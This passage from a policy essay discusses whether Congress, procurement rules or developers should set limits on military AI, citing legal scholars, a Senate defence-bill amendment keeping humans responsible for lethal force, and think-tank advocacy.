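Rozenshtein, Castro and Tillipman all conclude that neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive should set the limits on military AI. Rozenshtein wants Congress to specify which systems the military may buy, what suppliers must or must not build into them, and how much the public learns about their use. A law would apply to every supplier, which answers the futility problem, and it would survive a change of president. Castro adds that companies will treat safeguards as negotiable as long as contract pressure can remove them.

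The main objection is that legislatures are slow. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, proposes using procurement in the meantime. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), she argues that governments should exclude products that fail verifiable tests of compliance with the laws of war, and give bidders extra credit for qualities such as traceability. Suppliers would also have to accept a new legal review whenever an update significantly changed the system. Governments could then influence a system's design before they depended on it, but this requires a government that wants the limits, and the Pentagon was using its contracts to remove them.

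Congress has made some progress since the spring. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still pressing for robust limits in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

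Legislation would still leave some decisions to developers. A statute can forbid a class of weapon, but Congress can't know that last week's version of a model confuses ambulances with troop carriers, so the developer would still have a duty to warn. Congress might also expressly authorise a use that a developer thinks is wrong. The developer could then no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up, and the government would have a much stronger claim to go ahead. The developer could still decline to sell its own model for that use, unless it had already promised to supply it.
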